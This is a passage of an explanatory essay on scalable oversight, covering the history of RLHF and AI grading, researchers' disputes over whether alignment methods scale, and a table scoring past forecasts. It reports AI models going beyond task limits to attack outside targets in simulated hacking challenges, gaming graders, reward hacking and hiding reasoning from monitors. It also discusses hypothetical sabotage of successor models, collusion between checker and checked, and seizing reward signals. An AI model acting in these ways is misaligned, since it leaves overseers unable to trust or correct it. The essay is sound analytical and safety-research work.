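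The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra followed written rules much more reliably than rules it had to infer. The Institute used simulated hacking challenges that appeared to have internet access by accident, and earlier attempts at them had failed. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, compared with 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. In a subset of runs chosen because they were likely to provoke such attacks, Astra always considered the limits of its task in its reasoning and still often went beyond them. Rubric training could easily leave a model weaker at inferring rules, because a rubric rewards only what its writer thought to include. The Institute could not tell how far Astra's belief that the setting was simulated affected its behaviour.

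Models' awareness of being tested makes all these results harder to interpret. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high setting and 50.6% at the maximum setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence about whether the model was aligned. OpenAI also found that metagaming, its term for when a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored, increased slightly during Astra's training.

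To get closer to ordinary use, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with both models. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. The reduction was about as large when neither model mentioned being tested. But OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the chain of thought, and Astra's chains of thought contain less incriminating information than Sol's, so part of the improvement could come from Astra writing less down. The ExploitGym result avoids this problem because it counts attacks, but it covers one narrow situation. OpenAI's reason for releasing a model that is harder to monitor is Astra's better record on alignment tests, and some of that record depends on the monitoring.

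## Would these methods have appeared anyway?

Most of the methods that developers now use would probably exist without safety research, though some would have arrived later. The best evidence is about RLHF, because the people who built it have argued publicly about its effects. There is much less evidence about AI feedback, rubric grading and critique models, and it consists mainly of researchers' citations and stated goals.

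### How a safety project became a product

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) describes how RLHF, which all three 2018 proposals build on, came to be used in products. He first wrote about the subject in 2015. Most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they were not interested in the harder problems that would follow if it worked. He wanted to get the simple version working and then move on to those problems.

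At OpenAI in 2017, Christiano considered using feedback generated by a program, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use real people. Christiano hoped to have a first version of amplification running on language models by the end of 2018. An early language-model prototype was not promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who wanted to start with RLHF and go on to debate, then built a larger team. It finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. After Irving left, Christiano's team refined the method until it seemed ready for products, and a group led by Ryan Lowe deployed it. That work produced InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

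Safety researchers built this system, and their critics accept that. The two sides disagree about how soon someone else would have built a similar one, and whether the head start did more harm than good.

### Did RLHF mainly speed up commercial AI?

Christiano thinks others would have developed RLHF without him. In October 2023 he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that RLHF was a natural idea and that his contribution was "mostly a case of acceleration". He argued in his essay that RLHF made little difference to companies' revenue at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He expected it to matter more later, but thought this would also make companies more certain to develop it themselves. He guessed that his work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 put him among the 100 people who had most accelerated AI, though not the top ten, and that it had brought powerful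 AI forward by a few days.

He thought the head start was worth that drawback. Researchers could study how RLHF fails only once somebody had built it, and they needed the same machinery to try debate or recursive reward modelling. He also thought that holding the method back would only have delayed some of the progress, which would then have come faster and more abruptly once people realised how capable the models already were.

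One critic who replied to the essay found it baffling that it appeared two months after ChatGPT. He wrote that RLHF was approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as $10 billion of extra investment, and attributed at least half of its impact to RLHF. He also denied that companies would soon have developed RLHF anyway. He argued that GPT-3 had been available for well over a year, and the only capabilities-focused lab to set up its own RLHF system was Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff.

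Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use, talked directly to the public and revealed progress that most people had missed. He thought a model trained to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect. The critic doubted this, because RLHF gave developers finer control over what a chatbot said, and offensive or controversial remarks had been the biggest problem for earlier chatbots.

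OpenAI's own models offer a rough test of what a reward model adds. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the outputs that human reviewers rated highest, and later released text-davinci-003, which it trained with a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. One person who used the models most days said the large jump had come earlier, between the original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002, while another found ChatGPT clearly better at conversation than text-davinci-002. OpenAI may have changed other things between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Both also learned from human ratings of model outputs, so comparing them reveals little about how well a company could have done without collecting such ratings.

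The critic proposed a second test a few weeks later, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, began threatening and insulting users. The critic relied on guesses by Gwern, a well-known independent writer on AI, in believing that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, and concluded that the alternatives did not produce a sellable product. Another participant answered that Microsoft had trained Sydney badly. It repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, though neither of those used RLHF. Sydney could also search the web, and users deliberately planted pages for it to find. Because of these differences, Sydney's failure does not settle whether a sellable chatbot required RLHF.

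The two sides ended closer together than they began. The critic had in mind total AI investment of $200 to $500 billion in 2023, and Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have raised a total of that size by 2% to 5%. He estimated that releasing ChatGPT sped up progress towards artificial general intelligence by one to four weeks, while the critic estimated 8 to 16. All of these are guesses, and they concern ChatGPT as a whole, of which RLHF was one part. The critic also worried that ChatGPT had drawn Google and Microsoft into a race, which an estimate in weeks does not capture well.

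The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen makes a broader objection in *ASI existential risk* (2025). He argues that RLHF was crucial to ChatGPT's launch because it made the chatbot polite enough for users, governments and the media. He expects later alignment techniques to make AI more attractive to buy too, which brings very powerful systems closer. He thinks the power of those systems is the main danger, even if people keep control of them. He calls such work "market-supplied safety", meaning safety that companies pay for because it improves their products.

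The phrase also weakens part of the case against the researchers. If companies have good commercial reasons to develop a technique, they will probably do so without help, so the safety researchers' early work brought the harm forward by only a little. The critics therefore need it to be true both that RLHF was worth a great deal of money and that profit-seeking companies were slow to see this. The critic in the 2023 exchange argued for both, while Nielsen mainly argues for the first.

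In another reply to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a commenter objected to Christiano that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, the work achieved nothing, and if they would not have, it was harmful. Christiano answered that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that this is the main effect anyone has in most of science and engineering. That seems right, and it applies to the work's benefits as much as to its costs.

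### The origins of AI grading

The origins of AI feedback and related methods can be traced through what each group cited and what problem it set out to solve. Critique models have the clearest link to the 2018 proposals. McAleese and colleagues presented CriticGPT as a first step towards recursive reward modelling, and Jan Leike, who led the 2018 paper on that method, co-authored both of OpenAI's main papers on critiques.

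Constitutional AI is also linked to this earlier work, but more loosely. Bai and colleagues cite the amplification and debate papers as specific proposals for scaling supervision, but their method is closer to ordinary RLHF with a model replacing some of the raters, and it uses neither a tree of helpers nor a contest between debaters. Christiano recalls that his team at OpenAI had discussed using a model's predictions of people's judgements instead of collecting new data, once those predictions were good enough. Anyone with a capable model and high costs for human labels had a reason to try this.

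Others began using models as graders because human evaluation is slow and expensive. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, wanted a quicker way to compare chatbots. They found that GPT-4's preferences matched people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. They also found that model judges favoured longer answers and could be swayed by the order of the answers. This work came out six months after Constitutional AI, so it does not prove an independent discovery. But GPT-4 had been released in the meantime, and having a model that could grade reliably is enough to explain why people started using one to do so.

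Rubric grading has at least two sources. Mu and colleagues at OpenAI developed their rules partly in response to Constitutional AI. Gunjal and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, started with verifiable rewards and wanted something similar for medical and scientific questions that have no single checkable answer, so they had a model mark responses against a list of criteria. Even if OpenAI's safety team had never written its rules, the success of verifiable rewards would still have given developers a reason to look for a substitute on other tasks.

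Verifiable rewards depended least on oversight research. A chess program learns from whether it won, and rewarding code that passes its tests is the same idea. In *CodeRL* (2022), Le, Wang and colleagues at Salesforce were already using test results to train a model that writes programs. DeepSeek also chose such rewards for practical reasons.

Process supervision is a mixed case. Leike also co-authored *Let's Verify Step by Step*, but its first author, Hunter Lightman, worked on an OpenAI team called MathGen. In *Inside OpenAI's quest to make AI do anything for you*, he described the team's early work to TechCrunch as "trying to make the models better at mathematical reasoning". According to the article, people now consider that team instrumental to OpenAI's reasoning models. Safety and capability were not separate projects there, so it may be unclear which of them produced the method.

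Citations are an imperfect guide to influence. Researchers cite papers out of courtesy as well as because they used them, and they often learn ideas from colleagues they do not cite. A citation to the debate paper shows that a researcher knew about it, but not that they needed it.

### Could safety researchers have left it to others?

Christiano raised this question about decomposition and debate in 2023. He noted that both turn more computing power into better answers, which interests everyone, so perhaps alignment researchers should leave them to people who work on capabilities. He also thought there was less reason to pursue them outside the large labs, since the work benefits so much from scale. The argument he found most compelling against his own early work was that most attempts to go beyond RLHF did not work well on GPT-3 and started working on later models, so researchers could have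 waited and spent the time on something that suited small models.

He still thought it reasonable for safety researchers to push this work sooner and harder than others would. In his view, how well people turn computing power into better intelligence "without compromising alignment" was one of the main factors in whether AI turns out to be catastrophic.

The record since then suggests that capability researchers adopt only part of each idea. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, which improved accuracy on arithmetic and factual questions. They cite the 2018 debate paper as closely related, but their copies work towards agreement instead of competing before a weaker judge. That contest was supposed to catch a dishonest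 system, and it is missing because it does nothing for somebody who only wants better answers from a system that is trying to help. Similarly, sub-agents divide up the work but not the judging.

Companies may have commercial reasons to develop more of these methods as they train agents with more reinforcement learning, because reward hacking makes the product worse. In the talk *High-Compute Alignment & Control*, Noam Brown of OpenAI presented Stephen McAleer's view that alignment techniques must be able to use more computing power as agent training uses more. McAleer suggests training a grader against a second model that searches for outputs that fool it. Any company that loses time to reward hacking has its own reasons to build this. But the method needs correct answers to detect when the grader has been fooled, and McAleer uses the term "scalable oversight" only for methods that don't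 need them. Brown, who disagreed with parts of the presentation, acknowledged that such a grader might be robust on tasks with known answers but unreliable on others.

Safety researchers are therefore hardest to replace where there are no correct answers to train on. Christiano's essay recommended, among other directions, helping AI systems give more correct answers in fields where human overseers cannot easily judge the results and no other feedback exists. Obfuscated arguments are a good example. The problem arises when neither side of a debate can find the error, so a company would rarely discover it by examining its product's failures. Few people outside the safety field seem to have had a reason to spend years on this problem, and nearly all who did were safety researchers.

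### What evidence would settle it

The critic in the 2023 exchange suggested a useful test, which is to look for RLHF teams at organisations that did not descend from Christiano's group. If several had appeared by 2022, the head start was short. Anthropic doesn't count because of its founders' ties to that group. DeepMind built Sparrow in 2022 with human feedback, but Irving worked on that too. Nearly every large developer adopted RLHF after ChatGPT, but by then they had all seen it succeed, so their decisions don't show what they would have done on their own. The lack of an unconnected team before then slightly favours the critic. But Google and the open research project BigScience had each published work in 2021 on training models to follow instructions by imitation, which supports Christiano's claim that a substitute was on its way.

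A comparison of similar products with and without a method would also help. The closest available comparison is between OpenAI's two text-davinci models, and nobody has published a similar one for AI feedback. The Constitutional AI experiments show that AI labels of harm were good enough for training, but they don't show how long another developer would have taken to try using them.

Timing could be more informative. If unconnected groups all began using AI graders within a few months of getting a model good enough to grade, the model was probably the cause and the earlier proposals mattered little. If some groups had such a model but went years without AI graders until they read Constitutional AI, the paper made a difference. Settling this would require knowing when each developer first used a model as a grader in training, and who suggested it. Companies keep those records private, but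 researchers could interview the engineers involved, many of whom still work in the field.

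## How do the researchers judge their own progress?

By 2026, most of the people who had worked on scalable oversight agreed that current methods work fairly well on current models, and that nobody had shown the methods would work on systems that clearly outperform their supervisors. They disagreed about how well results on current models predict results on those systems. Most of them also had an interest in the answer. A researcher who leads safety work at an AI company has reasons to think the company's approach can succeed, while one who has founded an organisation to look for alternatives has reasons to doubt it.

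### The exchange of July 2023

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its superalignment programme and promised it a fifth of the company's computing power. The programme aimed to build an AI system about as good as a human alignment researcher, which would do much of the remaining research. A commenter on a public forum asked what had happened to amplification and debate, since so little had appeared about them. Jan Leike, who co-led the programme, and Paul Christiano, who had left OpenAI in 2021 and ran the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, answered.

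Leike said OpenAI still planned to pursue these methods. He expected much of the automated researcher's alignment to come from scalable oversight, because it would produce very precise training signals. The rest would come from studying how models generalise from easy tasks to hard ones, from tools for inspecting their inner workings, and from trying to make them fail. He thought people had made too much of obfuscated arguments, since there had never been a good reason to expect any of the 2018 methods to scale indefinitely. He did not expect the problem to hinder alignment research, the task he cared about most, for some time.

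He said the silence about debate came from few researchers wanting to run more toy tasks or more experiments with only human participants, and from language models not having been good enough to do much beyond writing critiques. OpenAI had tried a little more in the early days of GPT-4.

In his answer, Leike lowered the target set by the 2018 proposals. He wanted feedback good enough to align a roughly human-level system, which would then help with harder problems. This target is easier to reach, but it makes the plan depend on people being able to judge that system's research.

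Christiano agreed with much of this. He doubted that debate or amplification would scale indefinitely without major new ideas, which he was trying to find, and he considered obfuscated arguments a big part of the obstacle. But he saw little sign that they were a practical problem for systems only modestly better than people. Most work on debate and decomposition had run into more mundane difficulties. He also called decomposition a core part of every laboratory's default approach to alignment, though he was probably describing what the laboratories planned to rely on rather than how they trained their models. He said his main regret was having worked on decomposition too early, with GPT-3.

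Christiano and Leike differed more over what a supervisor should look at. Christiano was more afraid than Leike of letting AI systems evaluate the consequences of each other's actions, and he preferred to judge proposed actions without carrying them out. He thought Leike gave a larger role to carrying out the work and assessing the result, as a manager does with an employee. He was unsure of this reading, because Leike had called it an open question how much easier it is to check work than to do it when the checker can't try things out. For example, a reviewer can't safely test code by running it if it may contain a hidden backdoor.

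Christiano described what each choice costs:

- Judging on paper makes a system less competitive. It will come to know things about the consequences of its actions that its overseer does not, and it earns no reward for using that knowledge. A large loss of performance is also a warning, because it means the model understands things its overseers don't.
- Judging by results rewards a sufficiently capable system for seizing control of whatever measures the results, such as the sensors, the reward signal or its own computers.

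He thought that neither problem was large in 2023 and that developers could get a great deal of research out of AI systems before a takeover became a serious risk. After that, he thought, they would need new breakthroughs, supervision of the reasoning itself, or luck in how models generalise. He hoped OpenAI would measure the risk well enough to choose between the two kinds of supervision by experiment. In 2025 DeepSeek dropped process supervision in favour of checked answers, which shows how strong the incentive to train on results is.

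Leike asked more specifically whether a smart agent could sneak harmful work, such as code with a hidden flaw, past a motivated person who has a similarly smart AI assistant trained to help. According to Christiano, the safety of Leike's approach depends on the answer, whereas amplification depends on a huge tree of human helpers reasoning well. OpenAI's critique experiments are the closest anyone has come to testing Leike's question. But people planted the flaws in those experiments, and a capable model searching for flaws its overseers would miss might be much harder to catch.

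The commenter also questioned who should bear the burden of proof. In practice, critics had to produce convincing objections to get a laboratory to change course. He thought the laboratories should have much stronger theoretical foundations before trying to build an automated alignment researcher within four years.

### Whether results on current models carry over

In November 2025 Evan Hubinger, who leads the team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, argued that alignment was still a hard and unsolved problem. He called current models quite well aligned and said that current levels of investment were working, but he expected the problem to get substantially harder as models became more capable than their supervisors. He said that in his experience Anthropic still relied extensively on direct human review to catch alignment problems. He hoped this would change, but said the company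 was "very much not there yet". Anthropic had by then used AI feedback to train its models for several years, so his account is useful evidence of how far the company trusted that feedback.

Leike, who by then led Anthropic's Alignment Science team, sounded more hopeful a few months later. He told Transformer that developers could improve their safeguards step by step as their models improved, and elsewhere he argued that more capable models were turning out to be better aligned. But he said researchers were still working "on easy mode" because the models weren't really superhuman, and he and Hubinger agree that the evidence doesn't yet cover models that are.

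Ryan Greenblatt, who is chief scientist at Redwood Research and does not work for an AI developer, told Transformer that basic scalable oversight methods had worked better than he expected, though people had put less effort into developing them than he had hoped. He expected many things to break once models became far better than people.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who thought the evidence did carry over, left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. He argued that models learn a detailed concept of goodness from human writing before any reward training begins, and that reward training then changes them only a little. Current models behave more like people, which he thought should count against older arguments that an AI would pursue its goals ruthlessly.

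Hubinger replied that reward training would probably change models more as developers used more of it. If a task rewards gaining resources or avoiding being switched off, every model that scores well will have learned to do those things, however decent it was at first. He also drew the opposite lesson from the misbehaviour researchers had observed. Most of it was so exaggerated that anyone could recognise it, which suggested to him that nobody had yet seen what a capable model would do if it went wrong.

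Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the debate proposal, had left his post as chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute to co-found a nonprofit called Resolution when he spoke to Reed in June 2026. He said there would clearly be some kind of "phase shift", or sudden change, as systems passed human level, and none of today's data comes from beyond that point. He recalled arguing about this at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019 with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei expected a model trained on good behaviour to go on behaving well as developers scaled it up, while Irving thought it might jump in the wrong direction.

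That disagreement has lasted more than seven years, partly because both positions are consistent with models below human level behaving well. Irving accepts that better models generalise better, but thinks the companies rely on this too heavily. He also points out that a developer whose experiment produces a weak model notices and tries again, whereas a bad enough alignment failure may be impossible to reverse.

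He suspects that opinion inside the companies is skewed, because people who don't trust generalisation are less likely to stay. Independent organisations probably have the opposite skew, because worried people are more likely to stay. Agreement within either group therefore proves little. Each side's concessions are more informative, such as Leike's remark about easy mode and Greenblatt's remark that oversight had exceeded his expectations.

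### Whether small steps are enough

Many of the optimists argue that each generation of models can supervise the next, not that current methods would work directly on a superintelligent system. Garriga-Alonso compared this to mathematical induction. If model N is aligned, it can help align model N+1, which is only slightly more capable. For most of its training, N+1 will be the weaker of the two, so its developers can shape its values early. He thought Claude 3 Opus was good enough to start the chain. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, told Transformer that he was also hopeful about using aligned but weaker models to monitor stronger ones.

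Garriga-Alonso cited the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues as proof that the step from one model to the next works. This small study is weak support because its model was not trying to deceive anyone, and nobody used the participants' verdicts to train a successor. Garriga-Alonso later accepted that a proper test would probably have to wait for superhuman models, or use one fairly weak model to supervise a slightly stronger one.

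Hubinger agreed that this was the main plan and gave it a reasonable chance. One of his two worries was that a misaligned model might help to build its successor and align it with its own aims instead of the developer's. The model would only need to be able to pass the task on to a more capable one, not to take over the world. Such sabotage could be as simple as reversing the sign of an experimental result, which takes so little thought that it might not appear in the chain of thought. A commenter answered that a model unable to plan in writing could do far less damage, and that developers should be very happy to impose that limit.

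Hubinger also worried that the gap between one model and the next keeps growing, because he saw progress as a smooth exponential. A researcher who had worked on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, objected that this depends on how progress is measured. The index had risen in a roughly straight line over time, as had the top ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote between chatbots' answers. On those measures, each year's best model beats the last by about the same margin.

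The best evidence for exponential growth comes from METR, an organisation that measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. This length has doubled at regular intervals. If someone splits a two-hour task into two one-hour parts, an older model that completes one-hour tasks half the time has a 25% chance (0.5 × 0.5) of completing both. A newer model that completes two-hour tasks half the time has a 50% chance of completing the whole task. These figures are the same at every doubling, so the researcher saw the gap between generations as constant.

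This calculation assumes that someone can split the two-hour task cleanly in half. Hubinger replied that this is not always possible, and that the task here is overseeing a system smarter than oneself. So the argument about step size depends partly on how far hard problems can be decomposed, which Ought's experiments did not settle.

A constant gap is also not necessarily safe, since Engels and colleagues calculated low success rates for chains of overseers. The researcher who defended the constant gap expected progress to speed up once AI systems did most of the research. He thought progress would still be steady for a given amount of computing power and research labour, but supervisors would have less time to check each step.

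People who expect the worst from AI doubt that there will be many small steps near human level. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) gives the official position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about AI for two decades. It argues that computers usually pass through the human range quickly once they can do a task at all. In Go, programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest within a year.

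If that happened with research, a chain of supervisors would have few links that people could check. But Go programs learned by playing against themselves under fixed rules, whereas language models have learned largely from human writing and improved over years. Garriga-Alonso expected AI to take between five and 20 years to pass through the human range. The chain needs steps that are small in the skills the supervisor has to check, and neither the Go record nor an average over many benchmarks measures the size of those steps.

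The guarantees for prover-estimator debate assume that both players can use the same methods of reasoning, which Irving describes as a rule that one side must know what the other knows. This assumption is plausible when the players are copies of one model, especially if each can read the other's reasoning. It fails when one player is much stronger, because that player can make arguments the other cannot answer. A developer therefore could not safely use last year's model to criticise this year's. The new model would have to criticise itself, with the older model at most as the judge, which is roughly how Kenton and colleagues arranged their debate training in 2026.

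### Whether AI feedback already counts as success

In spring 2026 a senior alignment researcher published an essay whose argument rested on four graphs that contained no data and showed only how he thought several trends were going. He argued that developers had already passed the point where people could reliably supervise models at scale, and that alignment had nevertheless kept improving, avoiding a plateau that might have come when human feedback ran out. He thought the best news in AI safety so far was that models showed no significant scheming or collusion, because this allowed developers to use models to monitor other models.

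Several readers objected that the plateau was never a serious prediction for models at this level. They said that AI feedback had existed since 2022 and that the usual warning was about models clearly more capable than people. The author answered that AI already outperforms the typical paid labeller on many tasks, which is why so many researchers use models as judges. One critic replied that researchers would use AI judges even if they were worse than people, because they cost less and are more consistent.

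Both are right, but about different versions of the problem. The author's comparison with paid labellers is fair evidence that developers can get more from scarce human labels, which was the aim in 2016. It is much weaker evidence that they can supervise work that experts cannot judge, because paid labellers are not experts.

Critics also questioned whether alignment had improved. Developers train against whatever misbehaviour they find, so measured misbehaviour will fall whether or not the underlying problem improves. When the author asked one critic whether current models had a great deal of undetected misalignment, the critic said that nobody could reliably tell and that everyday use would not reveal it either. The author accepted that the measurements were uncertain, but he thought the gap between observed and actual alignment could only be so large.

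A former OpenAI employee distinguished two kinds of misalignment, which makes this disagreement easier to follow. A model may have learned its instructions imperfectly, so that it sometimes cheats or exaggerates, or it may be secretly working against its developers. The former employee agreed that one model can usefully check another in the first case, since even a flawed checker still roughly tries to follow its prompt. In the second case, the checker might ignore its prompt and cooperate with the model it is checking. The success of AI feedback so far is therefore good evidence that it works on careless models, but much weaker evidence that it works on deceptive ones.

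One reader pointed out that the graphs seemed to require only fixed improvements in alignment as capabilities multiplied. The author accepted that the requirement rises too, so the probability of an error should fall by some factor whenever capabilities grow tenfold. A developer whose grader is only a little better than last year's could therefore be further from meeting the requirement.

Christiano thinks current methods, including AI feedback, are useful for a limited time. In his Hinton Lectures of November 2026, he called the available fixes "promising but partial". Patel (2026), who interviewed him that month, reports in *Paul Christiano* that he thinks better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models.

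### Plans without a strong argument

Critics often complain that every AI company simply plans to have its AI systems work out how to align their successors. Rohin Shah, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, disputed this around the turn of 2026. He compared using AI help to hiring staff, which gets more work done but risks bringing in someone whose work only looks good. Nobody would describe hiring as the plan, he argued. He pointed to amplified oversight, his company's term for scalable oversight, as the clearest example of something that could scale to powerful AI. He thought his company's combination of better training and monitoring might even extend to superintelligence.

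Shah did not claim to have foreseen every difficulty. His approach was to forecast capabilities and risks some way ahead, work out how to deal with them, and repeat. When a critic asked for a detailed roadmap, he answered that large, novel projects such as start-ups don't usually work that way. This is a reasonable description of how research proceeds. But, as Shah acknowledged, methods must at some point carry over from systems that could not seize control to systems that could. He was confident that they would, mainly because he expected to have closed much of the gap by then.

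Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, took up the hiring comparison and asked Shah to imagine ten thousand copies of one new employee, each thinking 50 times faster than anyone else, with some working in the personnel department, screening future hires. If these employees sometimes cheated on assignments, misled their managers and were getting better at recognising tests, he argued, one bad decision in personnel could spread through the whole organisation. Shah replied that human employees also mislead their managers and are better at not getting caught. He said that if these were the only problems, he would be optimistic enough to work on something else. But he thought observations so far should not make anyone much less worried about models that scheme, because the models were not yet capable enough for their good behaviour to be strong evidence.

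Irving makes a similar judgement but draws a stronger conclusion. He told Reed that the leading companies' mix of character training, oversight and monitoring could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that it will. He wants governments to slow development while researchers look for such an argument. During a pause, he said, developers could even use safer methods that run two to ten times slower, whereas the hope in 2018 was for methods with little or no disadvantage in price or performance.

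Resolution is supposed to supply part of the missing argument. It plans to build small experiments and mathematical models that reproduce problems specific to systems above human level, since tests on leading models only cover systems below that level. Irving does not expect a complete proof of safety, but companies would know what to scale up if research showed that one family of training methods fails against a particular obstacle and another does not. He has a direct interest, as he announced a $160 million grant from the funder Coefficient Giving in 2026, presumably for Resolution. But he has held much the same view since his time at OpenAI.

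In a 2023 exchange, Leike and Christiano both thought obfuscated arguments were not yet a practical problem. In undated comments on the same forum, Irving says that experiments since 2020 have been too underpowered to detect the problem, so researchers have had little reason to study it closely. He contrasts them with the tests by Barnes and Christiano, who counted a method as working only if it worked very well. If Irving is right, the lack of practical trouble in 2023 was weak evidence that obfuscated arguments were not a problem.

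Irving is nonetheless hopeful that a weaker overseer can control a stronger system, and he explains why with a story about Lyndon Johnson. As majority leader in the US Senate, Johnson could decide when to hold a vote. He kept track of who was in the room and how they would vote, and called the vote when they favoured his side. Irving calls this a badly designed game in which nobody of equal skill opposed him. A second Johnson on the other side could have exposed the trick, and the rest of the Senate could then have changed the rule. Debate is meant to create such an opponent, but even an equally skilled opponent could not identify the trick in an obfuscated argument. Debate also requires an overseer who can see that a trick is unfair once somebody points it out, as the other senators had to.

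In August 2026 Irving argued with Yudkowsky for 90 minutes at ILIAD III, an alignment research conference. They began by taking turns stating beliefs they expected the other to reject, and each held a hand higher the more he disagreed. In gustaf's transcription of the recording, *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky said that superalignment was beyond the reach of current human institutions, or of any much like them. Irving signalled strong disagreement. They then discussed how Resolution could make a difference, followed by scalable oversight in depth.

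Irving and Yudkowsky disagree less than they seem to, because neither thinks the companies' present plans deserve confidence. Irving had said two months earlier that the plans lacked a strong argument, and Bensinger and colleagues had written that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would probably end in human extinction. Irving thinks more time, theory and better-designed training could solve the problem, while Yudkowsky doubts that existing institutions could solve it at all. More experiments with debate on current models would not change either man's mind much, but a theorem covering fragile arguments might, and so might a proof that no protocol can cover them.

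Christiano's position had also shifted by November 2026. In 2023 he had expected AI systems to do a great deal of useful research before a takeover became a serious risk, but he now told Patel that the risk could become severe within six to 12 months. By then he had spent about two years as head of safety at the US government's main AI agency and had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, where he sits on the committee that oversees safety. His main job is still at the Alignment Research Center, which is working on a theoretical backup in case today's methods fail. He was speaking for himself, and a severe warning is hardly in OpenAI's commercial interest, though it strengthens the case for a backup.

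According to Patel's summary, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligent system. Combining approaches could improve the odds. If three approaches each had a 40% chance and failed independently, at least one would work 78% of the time. But their failures probably aren't independent, because character training, oversight and monitoring all depend to some extent on models behaving in new situations as they did in old ones. Patel reports that the remaining hope is for AI systems to find the solution themselves while they rapidly improve.

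People would then have to judge whether the solution was any good, and Irving warns that a systematic bias in human judgement can defeat debate even when the debaters play perfectly. Many organisations plan to use scalable oversight to check automated safety research, and Irving writes that people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work.

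## Did anyone predict which ideas would work?

Researchers correctly predicted some obstacles, and a few predicted useful next steps, but nobody seems to have predicted which methods developers would adopt. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) counted amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling among the major contenders, but none of the three is known to have reached a released model in its original form.

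### A rule for scoring forecasts

Anyone who knows the outcome can read an old forecast generously, so the scoring rule has to come first. A statement counts as a forecast if its original wording has a date and events could have proved it wrong. "Likely", "probably" and an open guess qualify, but "might" does not. Published targets qualify too. There are three verdicts:

- Borne out: what the person expected has happened, in the conditions they described.
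- Failed: the opposite has happened, or the people who set a target have stopped pursuing it.
- Unresolved: anything else, including claims about conditions that nobody has yet created.

The rule applies equally to optimists and sceptics. An optimist's claim does not fail because nobody tried the method, and a sceptic's claim is not borne out if researchers dropped the method for a reason the sceptic did not give.

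This excludes some material. Christiano recalled later that he had hoped to run amplification on language models by the end of 2018, and Irving's account of his early argument with Amodei is also a later recollection. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Samuel Bowman described debate between AI systems before a human judge as his team's main agenda in this area, but that is not a forecast that it would work. A forecast that nearly everyone shares is also not very informative when it comes true. Leike published a list of reasons for optimism in December 2022, and Christiano objected the following year that it included results he would strongly have expected anyway and left out the things that had not yet worked.

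Earlier sections covered the sources of most forecasts in the table. The exception is *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), in which Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then both at OpenAI, called for experiments with people playing the part of the AI systems.

| Who and when | What they expected | What had happened by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2018 | Amplification would never get started, would fail with weak AI, or would kill everyone with a superintelligence | Nobody ran the full method on realistic tasks | Unresolved |
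| Yudkowsky, 2018 | Training on an easily checked result would be easier than ruling out hidden side effects | Automatic checks became a standard reward, and reward hacking followed | Borne out |
| Christiano, 2018 | A system nearly as capable as the one in training could guide its training | Models now grade and monitor models of similar ability | Borne out for current models |
| Irving and colleagues, 2018 | In debate, lying is harder than refuting a lie | Tests with people in 2020 produced false arguments whose flaw neither side could find | Failed as a general claim |
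| Christiano and colleagues, 2018 | Amplification would probably work on complex real tasks | It worked on puzzles, and nobody tested the full method on real tasks | Unresolved |
| Irving and Askell, 2019 | Experiments with people alone could answer questions that the AI of the time was too weak for | Such experiments revealed obfuscated arguments | Borne out |
| Irving and Askell, 2019 | Debate would help judges above some level of ability and make weaker ones worse | Results with AI judges fit loosely, and nobody has found the level for people | Unresolved |
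| Ought, 2020 | Its evaluation trees would reach five levels | It stopped at two and turned to building a research assistant | Failed |
| Barnes and Christiano, 2020 | Judges could trust only arguments small or robust enough for random checks | A 2026 theorem set much the same limit | Borne out, under the theorem's assumptions |
| Cotra, 2021 | If a lasting solution exists, practice on models that outperform non-experts would probably bring it sooner | Several small studies, no lasting solution | Unresolved |
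| Yudkowsky, 2021 | People would not find a single method that works at every level of capability | Nobody has found one | Unresolved |
| OpenAI, 2023 | It would solve the core technical problems of superintelligence alignment within four years | It dissolved the team in 2024 | Failed |

### What the forecasters saw and missed

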